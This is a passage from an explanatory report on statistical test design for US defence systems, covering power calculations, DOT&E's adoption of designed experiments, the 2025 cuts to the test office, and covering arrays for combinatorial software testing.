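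The 20% risk of a false alarm applies to each effect tested. Five factors have 5 main effects and 10 two-factor interactions, so if none of these effects is real, an average of three will still appear significant. That may be acceptable in an early screening test, where a false alarm leads to a few extra runs later, but it is harder to accept in a final report used to advise commanders to avoid certain conditions.

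The number of runs needed depends even more on the effect size than on the confidence level. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 126 runs, four times as many as detecting a difference of one standard deviation. In a plan for testing new seeker software on the Maverick missile, 48 runs gave 92% power to detect a difference of one standard deviation, but only 40% power to detect half that difference. Testers therefore have to decide what difference would matter to the people using the system, and estimate the standard deviation from earlier tests or similar systems.

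Johnson, Freeman and Simpson (2016) warn in *Statistical Power to Support Test Adequacy Decisions* that software packages give different values for power under what look like the same conditions. In a 20-run example from DOT&E, two packages put the power to detect the effect of a helicopter's flare type at 81% and 99.9%. Recalculating shows that the results differ because one package takes "one standard deviation" to be the difference between the two flare types, while the other takes it to be half that difference. Anyone comparing test plans therefore needs to know which definition the planners used.

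A test may also have high power to answer the wrong question. For the Remote Minehunting System, planners calculated that 112 mines gave a 93% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the overall detection rate and its required value. The chance of detecting a difference of that size between seabed and moored mines was only 56%. DOT&E objects to sizing operational tests by the overall figure because it depends only on the number of runs, not on how testers distribute them across conditions.

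### Pass/fail results

Now suppose the team records only whether the truck stopped in time, and that night lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. The calculation for 16 runs by day and 16 at night follows the same steps:

1. The standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/16 + 0.6 × 0.4/16) = 0.158.
2. The threshold for reporting an effect is 1.96 × 0.158, or 31 percentage points.
3. The true difference of 20 points lies 11 points below the threshold, or 0.70 standard errors. The observed difference exceeds the threshold 24% of the time.

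On average, the test would produce about 13 successes by day and 10 at night, but chance alone often produces a gap of three. Fisher's exact test, a stricter method for small samples, detects the drop only 13% of the time, so a team that finds "no significant difference" has learned very little. Detecting the drop 80% of the time would take about 158 runs.

This comparison makes pass/fail data look slightly worse than they are, because it assumes a smaller effect for them. If the truck succeeds whenever a normally distributed quantity, such as its stopping margin, is above zero, a drop in its success rate from 80% to 60% is a shift of only 0.59 standard deviations. With 32 runs, the power to detect that shift is 38% even if the team measures the margin itself. The same mismatch appears in official plans. One plan for JATAS, a missile-warning system, gives a power above 99% for a continuous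 measure and as low as 37% for a pass/fail one, but it assumes an effect four times as large, relative to the noise, for the continuous measure.

For equal effects, the advantage of continuous measurement depends on how rare failures are. The following totals give 80% power at the 5% level, again if the margin is normally distributed:

| Drop in success rate | Runs if scored pass/fail | Runs if the margin is measured |
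|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 158 | 92 |
| 95% to 90% | 864 | 238 |
| 99% to 98% | 4,632 | 424 |

Lillard and Freeman estimate that continuous measures can cut the size of a test by half or more, and OPTEVFOR says that pass/fail measures can need five to ten times the resources. Both figures are plausible, but the five-to-tenfold figure applies mainly to systems that rarely fail. The savings in the bottom row also depend on the tail of the distribution being normal, which a few dozen runs can hardly check.

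Many pass/fail requirements are based on something that can be measured on a continuous scale. DOT&E suggests replacing "detected the chemical within a minute" with the time to detection, and "hit or miss" with the miss distance. But the new measure still has to capture what matters. If a truck detected the dummy at 80 metres, classified it as a bush and drove into it, the run would score well on detection distance despite the collision.

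Modelling still helps when only pass/fail data exist. Lillard and Freeman describe a test in which a system had to keep track of moving targets. The average success rate for each condition taken separately was above 75%, but a logistic regression, which models how factors change the odds of success, showed that the system did far worse against large, fast targets at night. Lillard and Freeman note that timing how long the system held each track could have given the same insight with a fraction of the test's 168 runs.

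### Carrying results from one test to the next

In a *sequential* test, the team decides after each run or batch whether to go on and what to try next, instead of fixing the number of runs beforehand as in the tests described so far. The classic form, which grew out of ballistics testing in the Second World War, compares two hypotheses. Suppose the truck succeeds either 80% or 60% of the time under some condition, and the team accepts a 20% risk of error either way. A success is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 times as likely if the higher rate is true, and a failure is 0.4/0.2 = 2 times as likely if the lower rate is true. The team combines these ratios after each run and stops once the results so far are at least four times as likely under one rate as under the other. Two failures at the start end the test, as do five successes. If the true rate is 80%, the test takes about 11 runs on average, while a fixed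 test with similar risks takes 16.

The plan has to include the stopping rule. If there is no real effect, a team that runs an ordinary test at the 5% significance level, checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as an effect appears will wrongly report one far more than 5% of the time.

In a programme, the results of each test can shape the design of the next. Testers of the Joint Chemical Agent Detector, a portable alarm, ran each combination 16 times in one round and collected 10,000 data points. DOT&E concluded that the test had been much too big. Knowing how much the results varied, the testers cut the next round to six repetitions and fewer than 1,000 points, and could still fit a useful model. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) considers sequential methods the most relevant part of experimental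 design for weapons delivered in stages. When a stage brings only small changes, the National Academies advise using most of the runs to test the new subsystems and saving full operational tests for stages with substantial changes.

More ambitious methods plan several experiments together. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) surveys methods that produce a policy instead of a list of runs. The policy specifies which experiment to do next given any set of results so far, and accounts for the information later experiments could add.

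*Bayesian* methods carry over the results themselves. Analysts express what they knew before the test as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and update it with the new data. Suppose the truck succeeded in 18 of 20 developmental runs and then in 6 of 10 operational runs. With a flat prior, the operational runs alone give an estimated success rate of 58%. Including the developmental runs at full weight raises the estimate to 78%, and counting each as a quarter of a run gives 68%. The estimate depends heavily on this weight, which the 30 results can't determine.

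AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, points out that developmental data come from a related but different distribution. The course was closed, and engineers may have been on hand to fix the truck. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods* tells analysts to weight earlier data by relevance, to avoid priors so strong that operational results cannot change them, and to check how much the conclusion depends on the prior. When the gap is as wide as 90% against 60%, it may be more useful to find out what went wrong in the operational runs. It is safer to use earlier data to choose where to test, because a bad guess wastes runs but does not bias the estimate.

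### The assumptions

The small size of these designs depends on four assumptions:

- Only a few of the listed factors matter much. If most of them do, a fractional design adds many real effects together under the same label.
- Interactions among three or more factors are small. DOT&E considers models with main effects, two-factor interactions and curvature usually adequate for operational tests. Experience supports this in many fields, but no theorem guarantees it. Pass/fail scoring can produce a three-factor interaction, as when three obstacles each add 100 metres to the underwater vehicle's trip and its battery has 250 to spare.
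- The response changes smoothly between the tested levels. If the truck needs 45 metres of visibility and the team tests at 20, 60 and 100, a quadratic curve fits all three results perfectly but predicts 62.5% success at 40 metres, where the truck always fails, and 112.5% at 80. A logistic curve would at least avoid the impossible figure. Trained neural networks raise particular doubts about smoothness.
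- The system does not change during the test. A software patch halfway through means that the team has tested two systems. Random order spreads slow drift across all the conditions, and OPTEVFOR's analysts plot the results in run order to look for it, but neither can rescue a comparison if the patch arrived between the day runs and the night runs.

The error calculations also assume that the scatter is roughly normal and about the same across settings, and that runs do not influence one another. Repeated runs and plots of the model's errors can expose many violations of these assumptions. Checking for a sudden drop between levels takes extra runs at settings the original design left out, and a team with 32 runs seldom has many to spare.

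Even when every assumption holds, the model describes only the conditions the runs covered. DOT&E warns that experimental design offers no "magical" way to predict performance in untested parts of the envelope. The truck's equation may be accurate for dusty nights but still give no reliable estimate for snow.

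## How the Pentagon's test office made designed experiments the rule

Statisticians had developed most of these methods by the 1960s, but American weapon testers used them inconsistently until the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) began insisting on them around 2010. The evidence on this change comes from policy records and live tests of crewed systems and conventional weapons, such as helicopters, submarines and missiles.

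### From advice to agreement

In 1998 a National Research Council panel concluded that defence testers were not taking full advantage of modern statistics. *Report on the Test Science Roadmap* (Warner, 2013) lists the panel's main recommendations, which included that the armed services' test agencies make more use of experimental design and attach a confidence interval to every estimate of performance. For example, a tester who reported that a missile had hit eight targets out of ten would also have to report that the true hit rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

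The panel could only advise, and each service ran its own operational test agency. In February 2009, technical staff from several agencies met the test office and two experts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The agencies' commanders then signed a joint endorsement, DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation*. They agreed to consider designed experiments seriously in every test programme, to involve operators and a design expert from the start, and to use early test results to plan later tests.

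They also warned that the approach would "not necessarily reduce the scope of resources for adequate testing", and that each agency would need trained staff. Four years later Warner, the test office's science adviser, was still recommending that every agency have access to at least one person with an advanced degree in statistics, operations research or systems engineering.

### What Gilmore asked for in 2010

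J. Michael Gilmore became director of the test office in 2009. The agencies had endorsed designed experiments but still disagreed about how to apply them, and in October 2010 Gilmore told their commanders what he expected. He had leverage that the 1998 panel lacked, because major weapon programmes needed his approval for their test plans. DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) lists what he would look for:

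- a goal for the experiment, which had to reflect success in a complete mission under realistic conditions
- quantitative measures of that success
- the factors that affect those measures, with a plan that covers their levels broadly and concentrates on the most important
- a method for varying the factors across both developmental and operational testing
- statistical power and confidence, for the measures where they make sense.

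The demand for mission-oriented measures responded to a weakness in the services' requirements, which did not always address whether a system could carry out its mission. Warner describes a ground combat vehicle whose key requirements, to seat nine passengers, fit inside a C-130 transport aircraft and carry a particular radio, could have been met by a passenger van. An amphibious ship had key requirements for helicopter spots, storage spaces and top speed, which testers could have checked with a tape measure and a stopwatch.

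Planning both kinds of testing together lets a team control a factor in one phase and let it vary freely in another. Testers of the driverless truck could vary its load systematically on a closed course, then let soldiers load it as they pleased in the operational test. Officials could use statistical power and confidence to weigh the cost of more runs against the risk of missing a real effect. Gilmore said he did not want a "cookbook", because each programme would need its own compromises.

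The test office backed the memo with a guidebook for writing test plans, courses for its staff, and research money for four universities. In 2012 the Pentagon's developmental testers adopted a similar plan and set up a centre to advise an initial 20 programmes.

### The dispute with the Navy's test force

In June 2013 Gilmore accused OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test command, of misapplying designed experiments. DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) is his six-page memo to the command, whose commander had signed the 2009 agreement. The Navy's planners did calculate power and confidence, but mostly for testing whether the system's average performance across all conditions beat the threshold in its requirements document.

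Gilmore considered that average close to meaningless. A system that works perfectly in half its conditions and never in the other half averages 50%, and a ship's captain needs to know which conditions are which. Averages can also mislead when testers compare tests. In a follow-on test of Virginia-class submarines, described in the case studies that DOT&E published that July, the sonar seemed to detect fewer mines than before. The minefields had contained different mixes of mine types, and when analysts compared results for the same types, the performance of the submarine's chin sonar had not changed significantly. Suppose, for example, that a sonar detects 90% of one type and 50% of another. It will find 82% of the mines in a field where four-fifths are the easy type, and 58% where four-fifths are the hard type.

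Aiming at the threshold also narrowed the conditions the Navy tested. The Navy uses the Evolved Sea Sparrow missile to defend ships against raids of two or more missiles, but the draft test plan concentrated on attacks by a single missile because the requirement did.

The plans called for recording other conditions without controlling them. For a new amphibious assault ship, LHA-6, planners intended to note the angle from which each target arrived. The angle could affect the result because the ship's guns do not cover every side equally, and the testers could have set it because they were steering the targets by remote control.

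In tests of a guided rocket, all the low-altitude shots were at short range and all the high-altitude shots were at long range, so nobody could tell whether altitude or range had caused the difference in performance.

The Navy's manual warned testers that adding conditions unnecessarily "can exponentially grow the size of the test". Gilmore agreed that this happens with full factorial designs but pointed out that many other designs avoid it. He also warned against removing a condition and then cutting the runs assigned to it. Suppose a 48-run test covers four sea environments equally, and the team drops one environment along with its 12 runs. The standard error for the effect of any balanced two-level factor rises by 15%, because all 48 runs contributed to that estimate.

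The Navy's approach had some justification, because a threshold is the performance the service agreed to buy, and a test against it shows plainly whether the system meets it. Gilmore accepted a single test against the threshold where the system must meet it, as with body armour, or where testers can't vary any factors. He also credited the command with finding good continuous measures for several ships and aircraft, and with two recent plans, both for aircraft self-protection systems, that did not rely on an overall average.

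Gilmore asked for specific proposals within 60 days. The Navy command does not appear to have published a reply, so its side of the argument is known mainly from the lines of its manual that he quoted. Its later practice suggests that he largely won the argument. By July 2013 its manual included a procedure for deciding which factors to vary, hold constant or record, and its 2020 handbook teaches split-plot designs and warns against pass/fail measures.

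### Why the placement of runs matters

Four weeks after the Navy memo, Gilmore sent guidance to all five test agencies. Many planners were still judging a test by the statistical power of a single comparison with the threshold, regardless of where the runs fell. DOT&E told them that "neither placement nor number of points can be neglected."

Suppose testers have 12 shots to find out how a missile's miss distance changes with range, between 1 and 5 kilometres. If they fire six at each end, the standard error of the change per kilometre is 0.14 times the shot-to-shot scatter. If they fire six at 2.5 kilometres and six at 3.5, it is 0.58 times the scatter, and they would need 192 shots to match the first plan. Yet both plans measure the average miss distance equally precisely, so a calculation based on the average can't tell them apart. (A careful planner would move a few shots to the middle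 to check for a curve.)

The guided rocket's test plan would also have passed that kind of calculation, but it would have failed a check on individual factors because altitude and range always changed together.

DOT&E found a similar weakness in an earlier test of the Stryker Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle that supports infantry with a large gun. The Army had run 16 mock battles with four factors: three types of mission, four of terrain, three levels of threat, and day or night. That makes 72 combinations. Analysts later compared the test with three alternatives, all at 80% confidence:

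| Design | Missions | Power, from the weakest to the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| The test as carried out | 16 | 0% to 53.1% |
| Small optimal design | 16 | 36.8% to 71.7% |
| Large optimal design | 36 | 64.7% to 93.4% |
| Full factorial | 72 | 88.5% to 99.8% |

All 16 missions took place in urban or mixed terrain, so the test produced no evidence about forest or desert. The optimal design of the same size covers every combination of mission type and terrain. The Army chose differently because some units had already used the vehicle in a training exercise and in Iraq, and planners wanted the new test to fill gaps in that experience. But the earlier evidence was weak, since nobody had controlled the conditions or instrumented the vehicles.

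The results also show how much the conclusions depend on which response is measured. The units won five of eight battles against a strong enemy and six of eight against a weaker one, a difference too small to mean anything with so few battles. But they lost 11 of their 24 Mobile Gun vehicles against the strong enemy and only one of 24 against the weaker one. Losses within the same battle are not independent, but the gap is still hard to ignore.

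### A designed experiment with attack helicopters

The Mobile Gun comparison was made on paper after the test. For the Apache Block III, an upgraded attack helicopter, the team planned an experiment in advance and ran it during a 2012 exercise in the California desert. The experiment tested whether units with the new helicopter did better than units with the older Block II.

The team chose four factors with two levels each: the helicopter (new or old), support from a drone (yes or no), light (day or night) and the mission (attack or reconnaissance). Flying each of the 16 combinations twice would take 32 missions. A panel scored every mission from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success). The planned power to detect an effect of one standard deviation was 93%, at 80% confidence.

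The units completed 28 missions. They flew one combination four times and two not at all, which lowered the power to between 85% and 89%. The plan still worked despite these changes because each factor had at least ten missions at each level.

The two helicopters had almost the same average scores (p = 0.83), as did the two kinds of mission. Night missions did somewhat better than day missions, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Drone support was the only factor that met the test's own standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08), but missions with a drone scored about one point lower, the opposite of what the Army wanted. Five of the 15 missions with a drone were complete failures, compared with none of the 13 without one.

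This result is only suggestive, because with four factors, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 28% of the time. But the analysts also had a plausible explanation from watching the missions. Before one successful mission, the crews spent 45 minutes on the ground studying targets through the drone's camera. The next mission started in a hurry without that preparation, and failed. At other times the drone distracted the pilots. The analysts concluded that drones helped when they gave crews accurate information early, and that the Army needed better tactics for using them.

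The two helicopters had similar average scores, but the new one's scores may have been more spread out. Eight of its 16 missions were complete successes and four were complete failures, while the older helicopter's scores clustered nearer the middle. The evidence for this difference is weak, though a commander would probably want to know about it.

The four factors explained only 20% of the variation in scores. Within conditions, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. An effect of one standard deviation, which had seemed modest in the plan, was therefore very large, and the test had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect half that size. The test could rule out a huge difference between the two helicopters, but not a smaller one that might still matter in combat. For the next test, the analysts proposed replacing the factors with the quality and timing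 of the crews' information and the number of enemy vehicles.

### Cost, free play and artificial conditions

Supporters of designed experiments often promised savings. Engineers had tested the Navy's SPY-1D radar at 2,880 test points, changing one factor at a time. DOT&E's analysts calculated that a designed experiment would have needed about a tenth as many points. An optimal design for a new air-to-ground missile reduced 1,080 possible targeting conditions to 68 shots. For an F-15 software upgrade, the estimated saving was a more typical 10%.

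These savings are relative to a test meant to answer the same questions. A programme that had only planned to check one average may well need more runs to find out how performance varies, so the agencies' 2009 warning was sensible. Test planners for the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines, found that they needed more torpedo drops. They got them at no extra cost to the Navy by sharing events with a separate torpedo test, but not every programme has a suitable test to share.

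Loss of free play is a more serious worry. In a mock battle, each side chooses how to fight, and allowing surprises is much of the purpose. If testers dictate every move to make runs comparable, they no longer measure how the sides would fight. The analysts of the Mobile Gun test noted that human decisions limit how closely a battle can be repeated, and that such exercises have far more sources of variation than testers can control.

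The Apache team set the conditions at the start of a mission and left the tactics to the crews. Its members insisted that the design must not take precedence over realism, and they accepted noisy data as a result. For the follow-up test, they proposed a tightly controlled phase and a separate demonstration phase. This seems the right compromise for a live exercise, though small effects will usually go undetected.

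Planners can also make a test unrealistic by giving rare situations as many runs as common ones, because the overall average then reflects a mix of conditions that nobody expects in combat. To correct for this in the design, testers planning 140 trials of a military satellite broadcast service assigned 25 to each of the four most common uses and five to each of the other eight. Under the Air Force's procedure for choosing factors, which the Navy adopted, testers can demonstrate a level that is rare in service a few times without building it into the main experiment. That saves runs, but a few demonstrations provide little statistical power if the rare condition turns out to be the dangerous one.

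Random run order can also look artificial to a military unit. When analysts planned a test of aircraft jammers, they let the crews rearrange the engagements to fit a realistic flight, as long as the order did not become systematic.

By 2013 the test agencies had partly adopted designed experiments. Warner found that test plans had improved, but that testers did not always achieve the planned conditions in the field. Some agencies designed a test to separate the effects of many factors and then reported a single average, which lost most of the benefit. Warner and the analysts behind these case studies worked for or with the test office, so they had reason to favour its policy. The case studies show that designed experiments can produce more informative tests for a given number of runs, but not that weapons tested this way had fewer hidden faults in service.

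### The current rules for autonomous systems

In November 2025 the Department of Defense's *T&E Memoranda* page still listed the 2009 agreement, Gilmore's 2010 memo and both of his 2013 memos as general guidance. But rules issued in December 2024 are less specific about method. The Department's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) calls for scientific rigour in all operational testing, and mentions design of experiments as one example of the science to use, alongside statistical inference and big data analytics. A companion manual on test master plans cancelled the test office's guidebook, which had first appeared under Gilmore.

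DoD Manual 5000.101 is the main document for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its examples of up-to-date methods come from software testing and include combinatorial testing, the subject of the next section. DoD requires testers to define the space in which the system will operate, collect evidence, and explain how that evidence supports a judgement about performance "across the full space". The team testing the driverless truck would have to explain how its trips, simulations and component tests support conclusions about conditions it did not try, so a few successful trips would not be enough.

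DoD also wants AI components to be tested on a separate set of data that the developers never see. These data must resemble real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. To judge whether a test is adequate, testers may measure its coverage by how much the test data differ from the training data, or by how the combinations of features in the test data compare with those in the operational environment. The manual sets no minimum for power or confidence, so two teams could run tests of very different strength and both comply.

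The 2024 version of the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. DoD said it would extend the manual to both once test procedures for them matured. The manual applies to a truck with an image classifier, but it has no procedures for testing the truck's driving policy if that was trained by reinforcement learning.

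Rules this general depend on experienced reviewers. The manual has no fixed formula for detecting that two factors always change together, or that a plan contains no runs in the forest, so a reviewer has to notice these problems.

### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the test office. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, he called some of its work redundant and non-essential and argued that it slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. The order put the office's senior civilian executives on leave and ended all contractor support within seven days, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days.

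The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that authorised civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the positions down by area, but its figures add up to only 89 before the order and may leave some positions out. They add up to 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The group that oversees land weapons fell from 19 positions to 4, then regained one.

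The number of programmes the office oversaw also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know. Much new technology now goes through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on this route.

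The end of contractor support reduced the test office's statistical expertise. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, had supplied many of the analysts who wrote the office's case studies and taught its staff about statistical power. It also managed the office's store of raw test data, which the staff couldn't access for about two months. Without earlier results, an office will struggle to estimate how much scatter to expect in a new test, and so how many runs the test needs.

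GAO concluded that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that weapons had become more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. This was the judgement of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not identify a particular weapon that had reached troops this way. Their concern is still reasonable, since faults in a test plan are easy to miss without time and relevant knowledge. Congress has since required the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, including money for outside research centres.

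The services' own testers might make up for some of the lost review, but the rules they follow also have gaps. In December 2025 GAO found that Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most of the spending largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds, both of which the test agencies had endorsed in 2009.

### The end of public test reports

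For decades the test office published unclassified annual reports on the weapons it oversaw. By 31 July 2026 all of them had disappeared from its website. Warren and Norcross complained about this in their letter, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported it that August. The two legislators argue that Congress always intended the reports to be public, but the passage of law they quote requires only that the director give Congress an unclassified, unrestricted version of any report that is classified or restricted.

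The watchdog group POGO has archived the old reports and oversight lists, so researchers can still study past tests. For new tests, they may have to depend on what Congress, the services or the manufacturers choose to release. If the Army announces that a driverless truck succeeded in 90% of its trials, outsiders may be unable to find out how many of those trials took place at night, in dust or under jamming.

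## Covering arrays and combinations of conditions

A covering array lets testers try every small combination of conditions at least once, even for a system with dozens of factors, but it doesn't provide the estimates that a designed experiment does. The method comes from software testing, and most of the evidence for it comes from fault records and experiments on programs with planted bugs.

### Finding faults instead of estimating effects

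Some faults appear only when two conditions coincide. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a recalled medical ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Two of the three authors worked at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement laboratory, which has led much of the research on combinatorial testing.

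In a designed experiment, a factor typically raises or lowers a measured response, and analysts estimate by how much. In a program, a combination of conditions may instead trigger code that otherwise never runs. If that code is wrong, the program usually fails every time that combination occurs, so one run with it is enough to reveal the fault.

The half-size truck experiment, which could not separate the effect of speed from the light-dust interaction, shows the difference. Its four runs were night, clear and slow; day, dusty and slow; day, clear and fast; and night, dusty and fast. They form a covering array for pairs, because any two of the factors appear in all four combinations of their levels. In the one run with both night and dust, the truck detects the dummy too late to stop. The team has found a dangerous condition but can't yet tell which factors caused the late detection.

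Designed experiments usually have fewer than ten factors, according to Kuhn and colleagues, and analysts generally treat interactions among three or more factors as error. Software may have 50 to 100 inputs and settings, and testers use the stronger covering arrays to look for those interactions. Because the testers don't fit a statistical model, they don't need each combination to appear the same number of times, which often saves runs.

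### Nine runs for four factors

Four of the driverless truck's factors (light, load, people on the track and satellite navigation) have three levels each. Trying every combination would take 3^4 = 81 runs. Nine runs can cover every pair of levels, and a tester can build the array by hand:

1. Write down the nine combinations of light and load. No array for pairs can be shorter, because these nine must all appear.
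2. Fill in the people column. For the three day runs, write none, one, group. For dusk, start one place later (one, group, none), and for night one place later again (group, none, one).
3. Fill in the navigation column in the same way, but shift in the opposite direction.

| Run | Light | Load | People | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Empty | None | Normal |
| 2 | Day | Half full | One | Weak |
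| 3 | Day | Full | Group | Jammed |
| 4 | Dusk | Empty | One | Jammed |
| 5 | Dusk | Half full | Group | Normal |
| 6 | Dusk | Full | None | Weak |
| 7 | Night | Empty | Group | Weak |
| 8 | Night | Half full | None | Jammed |
| 9 | Night | Full | One | Normal |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of levels. Four factors make six pairs of factors, so there are 54 pairs of levels to cover, and each run covers six. Nine runs are therefore the fewest that can cover every pair, and each appears exactly once. An array in which every combination appears equally often is called an *orthogonal array*. Orthogonal arrays do not exist for many mixtures of factors and levels. A covering array requires only that each combination appear at least once. Adding a fifth three-level factor to the truck's list forces some pairs to repeat, and the smallest covering array then has 11 runs.

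The nine runs cover only a third of the 108 possible triples. No run has a group of people on the track at night with navigation jammed, so the team would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

### How arrays grow

The usual notation for a covering array is CA(*N*; *t*, *k*, *v*), where *N* is the number of runs, *t* the strength, *k* the number of factors and *v* the number of levels per factor. The truck's array is a CA(9; 2, 4, 3). When factors have different numbers of levels, testers write each number of levels with an exponent showing how many factors have it, so 2^7 3^2 means seven two-level factors and two three-level ones.

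*Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) gives a short proof that covering arrays grow slowly as factors are added. Twenty three-level factors form 190 pairs of factors and 1,710 pairs of levels. A random run has a 1 in 9 chance of including a given pair of levels, so after *N* random runs the expected number of pairs still missing is 1,710 × (8/9)^*N*. At 64 runs this is 0.91, and because the average is below one, at least one set of 64 runs must miss none. Forty factors have 7,020 pairs of levels, and the same calculation gives 76 runs, only 12 more than for twenty factors.

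Raising the strength costs much more. For twenty three-level factors, the calculation gives:

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Runs that are certain to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,710 | 64 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 274 |
| 4 | 392,445 | 1,037 |
| 5 | 3,767,472 | 3,672 |
| 6 | 28,256,040 | 12,499 |

Even 12,499 runs are few compared with the 3.5 billion combinations of all twenty factors, but they are far too many for live trials, so high strengths are practical only in simulation or on software alone. For *k* factors with *v* levels each, the number of runs at strength *t* grows roughly as *v*^*t* times the logarithm of *k*, so extra levels also add many runs. With ten levels per factor, an array of strength 4 needs at least 10,000 runs.

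Computer programs do better than these guarantees because they choose runs instead of drawing them at random. Fewer than 27 runs can cover every pair for any number of three-level factors below 60, according to *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2012). Most practical algorithms are greedy, taking the best available step each time without looking ahead. One called AETG adds one run at a time, looking for a run that covers as many of the remaining combinations as possible. The IPO algorithms, which NIST uses in its free ACTS program, add one factor at a time. They fill in the new column so that it covers as many combinations as possible, then add runs for the ones left over. Neither method is certain to find the smallest array.

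The first runs of an array cover many new combinations, and the last cover very few. In *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), Sarkar and Colbourn found that early runs drawn at random do almost as well as carefully chosen ones, so their algorithms draw the early runs at random and search carefully only for the last ones. This also saves memory, because a program that tracked every combination for 54 three-level factors at strength 6 would need a list of 18.8 billion entries.

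A team that runs out of time partway through a covering array may lose little coverage. In *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (2016), a talk to defence statisticians, Rick Kuhn of NIST gave the example of 30 on-off factors. Covering every combination of settings for any three factors takes 33 tests, but 18 tests cover about 95% of those combinations.

### Forbidden combinations and the order of events

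Some combinations in an array may be impossible or forbidden. Suppose the test range permits jamming only by day. Removing runs 4 and 8, which break this rule, also removes ten permitted pairs, because each pair appears in only one run. The repaired array needs at least 11 runs. Jamming needs three day runs to cover all three loads, normal and weak navigation need at least one day run each, and dusk and night still need three runs each. The restriction cuts the number of possible combinations from 81 to 63 but makes the array longer. Programs such as ACTS accept such restrictions and generate arrays that satisfy them.

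Arrays can also cover the order of events. Kuhn's example is a system whose operators connect six devices, including a range finder, a satellite link and a drone. They can connect them in 720 orders, but ten runs cover every possible order of any three devices. Two runs are enough for pairs, because any sequence and its reverse put each pair of events in both orders. The truck would receive its new destination before its radio failed in one run and after it failed in the other.

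### How many conditions a failure needs

To choose a strength, testers need to know how many conditions it takes to trigger a fault. If no fault needs more than four, an array of strength 4 can expose them all, provided that the testers chose the right levels and can recognise a wrong result. NIST began collecting data on this question in 1999. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the cumulative percentage of failures that testers could trigger with a given number of conditions:

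| Software | 1 | 2 or fewer | 3 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 6 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (planted bugs) | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

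Testing every pair of conditions would have caught nearly all the failures in medical devices but only 62% of those in network security software. No failure in any of the six groups needed a combination of more than six conditions to trigger it.

The records behind the table vary in detail. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) drew on 329 error reports for the NASA database, but only 109 of 342 medical device recalls included enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports did not make clear which conditions were necessary. The analysts counted the doubtful ones, so a few of the high numbers may be overstated.

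The structure of programs partly explains why most failures involve only a few conditions. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 7,685 of the branching statements in avionics software, which check conditions to determine what the program does next. About 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on one or two, although one statement depended on 19. Failures generally involved more conditions than branching statements did, perhaps because testing and use remove the simplest faults first.

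NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but also says that no array guarantees finding every defect. The fault records can't establish an upper limit on the number of factors, because they contain only failures that people noticed and diagnosed. If each condition holds in a tenth of all uses, independently of the others, a fault that needs two conditions appears once in a hundred uses, while one that needs eight appears once in a hundred million and may never be recorded.

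Exhaustive tests provide better evidence. NIST had written 36,626 tests for a web standard, covering every combination of the chosen levels. According to Kuhn, an array of strength 4 with 1,818 tests, about 5% of the total, found every failure that the full set had found. No failure in that software needed a combination of more than four of the tested levels. But as Kuhn and Reilly (2002) point out, testers can never know in advance how many conditions must combine to trigger the faults in a new system.

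### Whether the pattern holds for autonomy

Nobody has yet shown that the interaction rule holds for autonomous systems in general. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) lists whether it does as an open research question.

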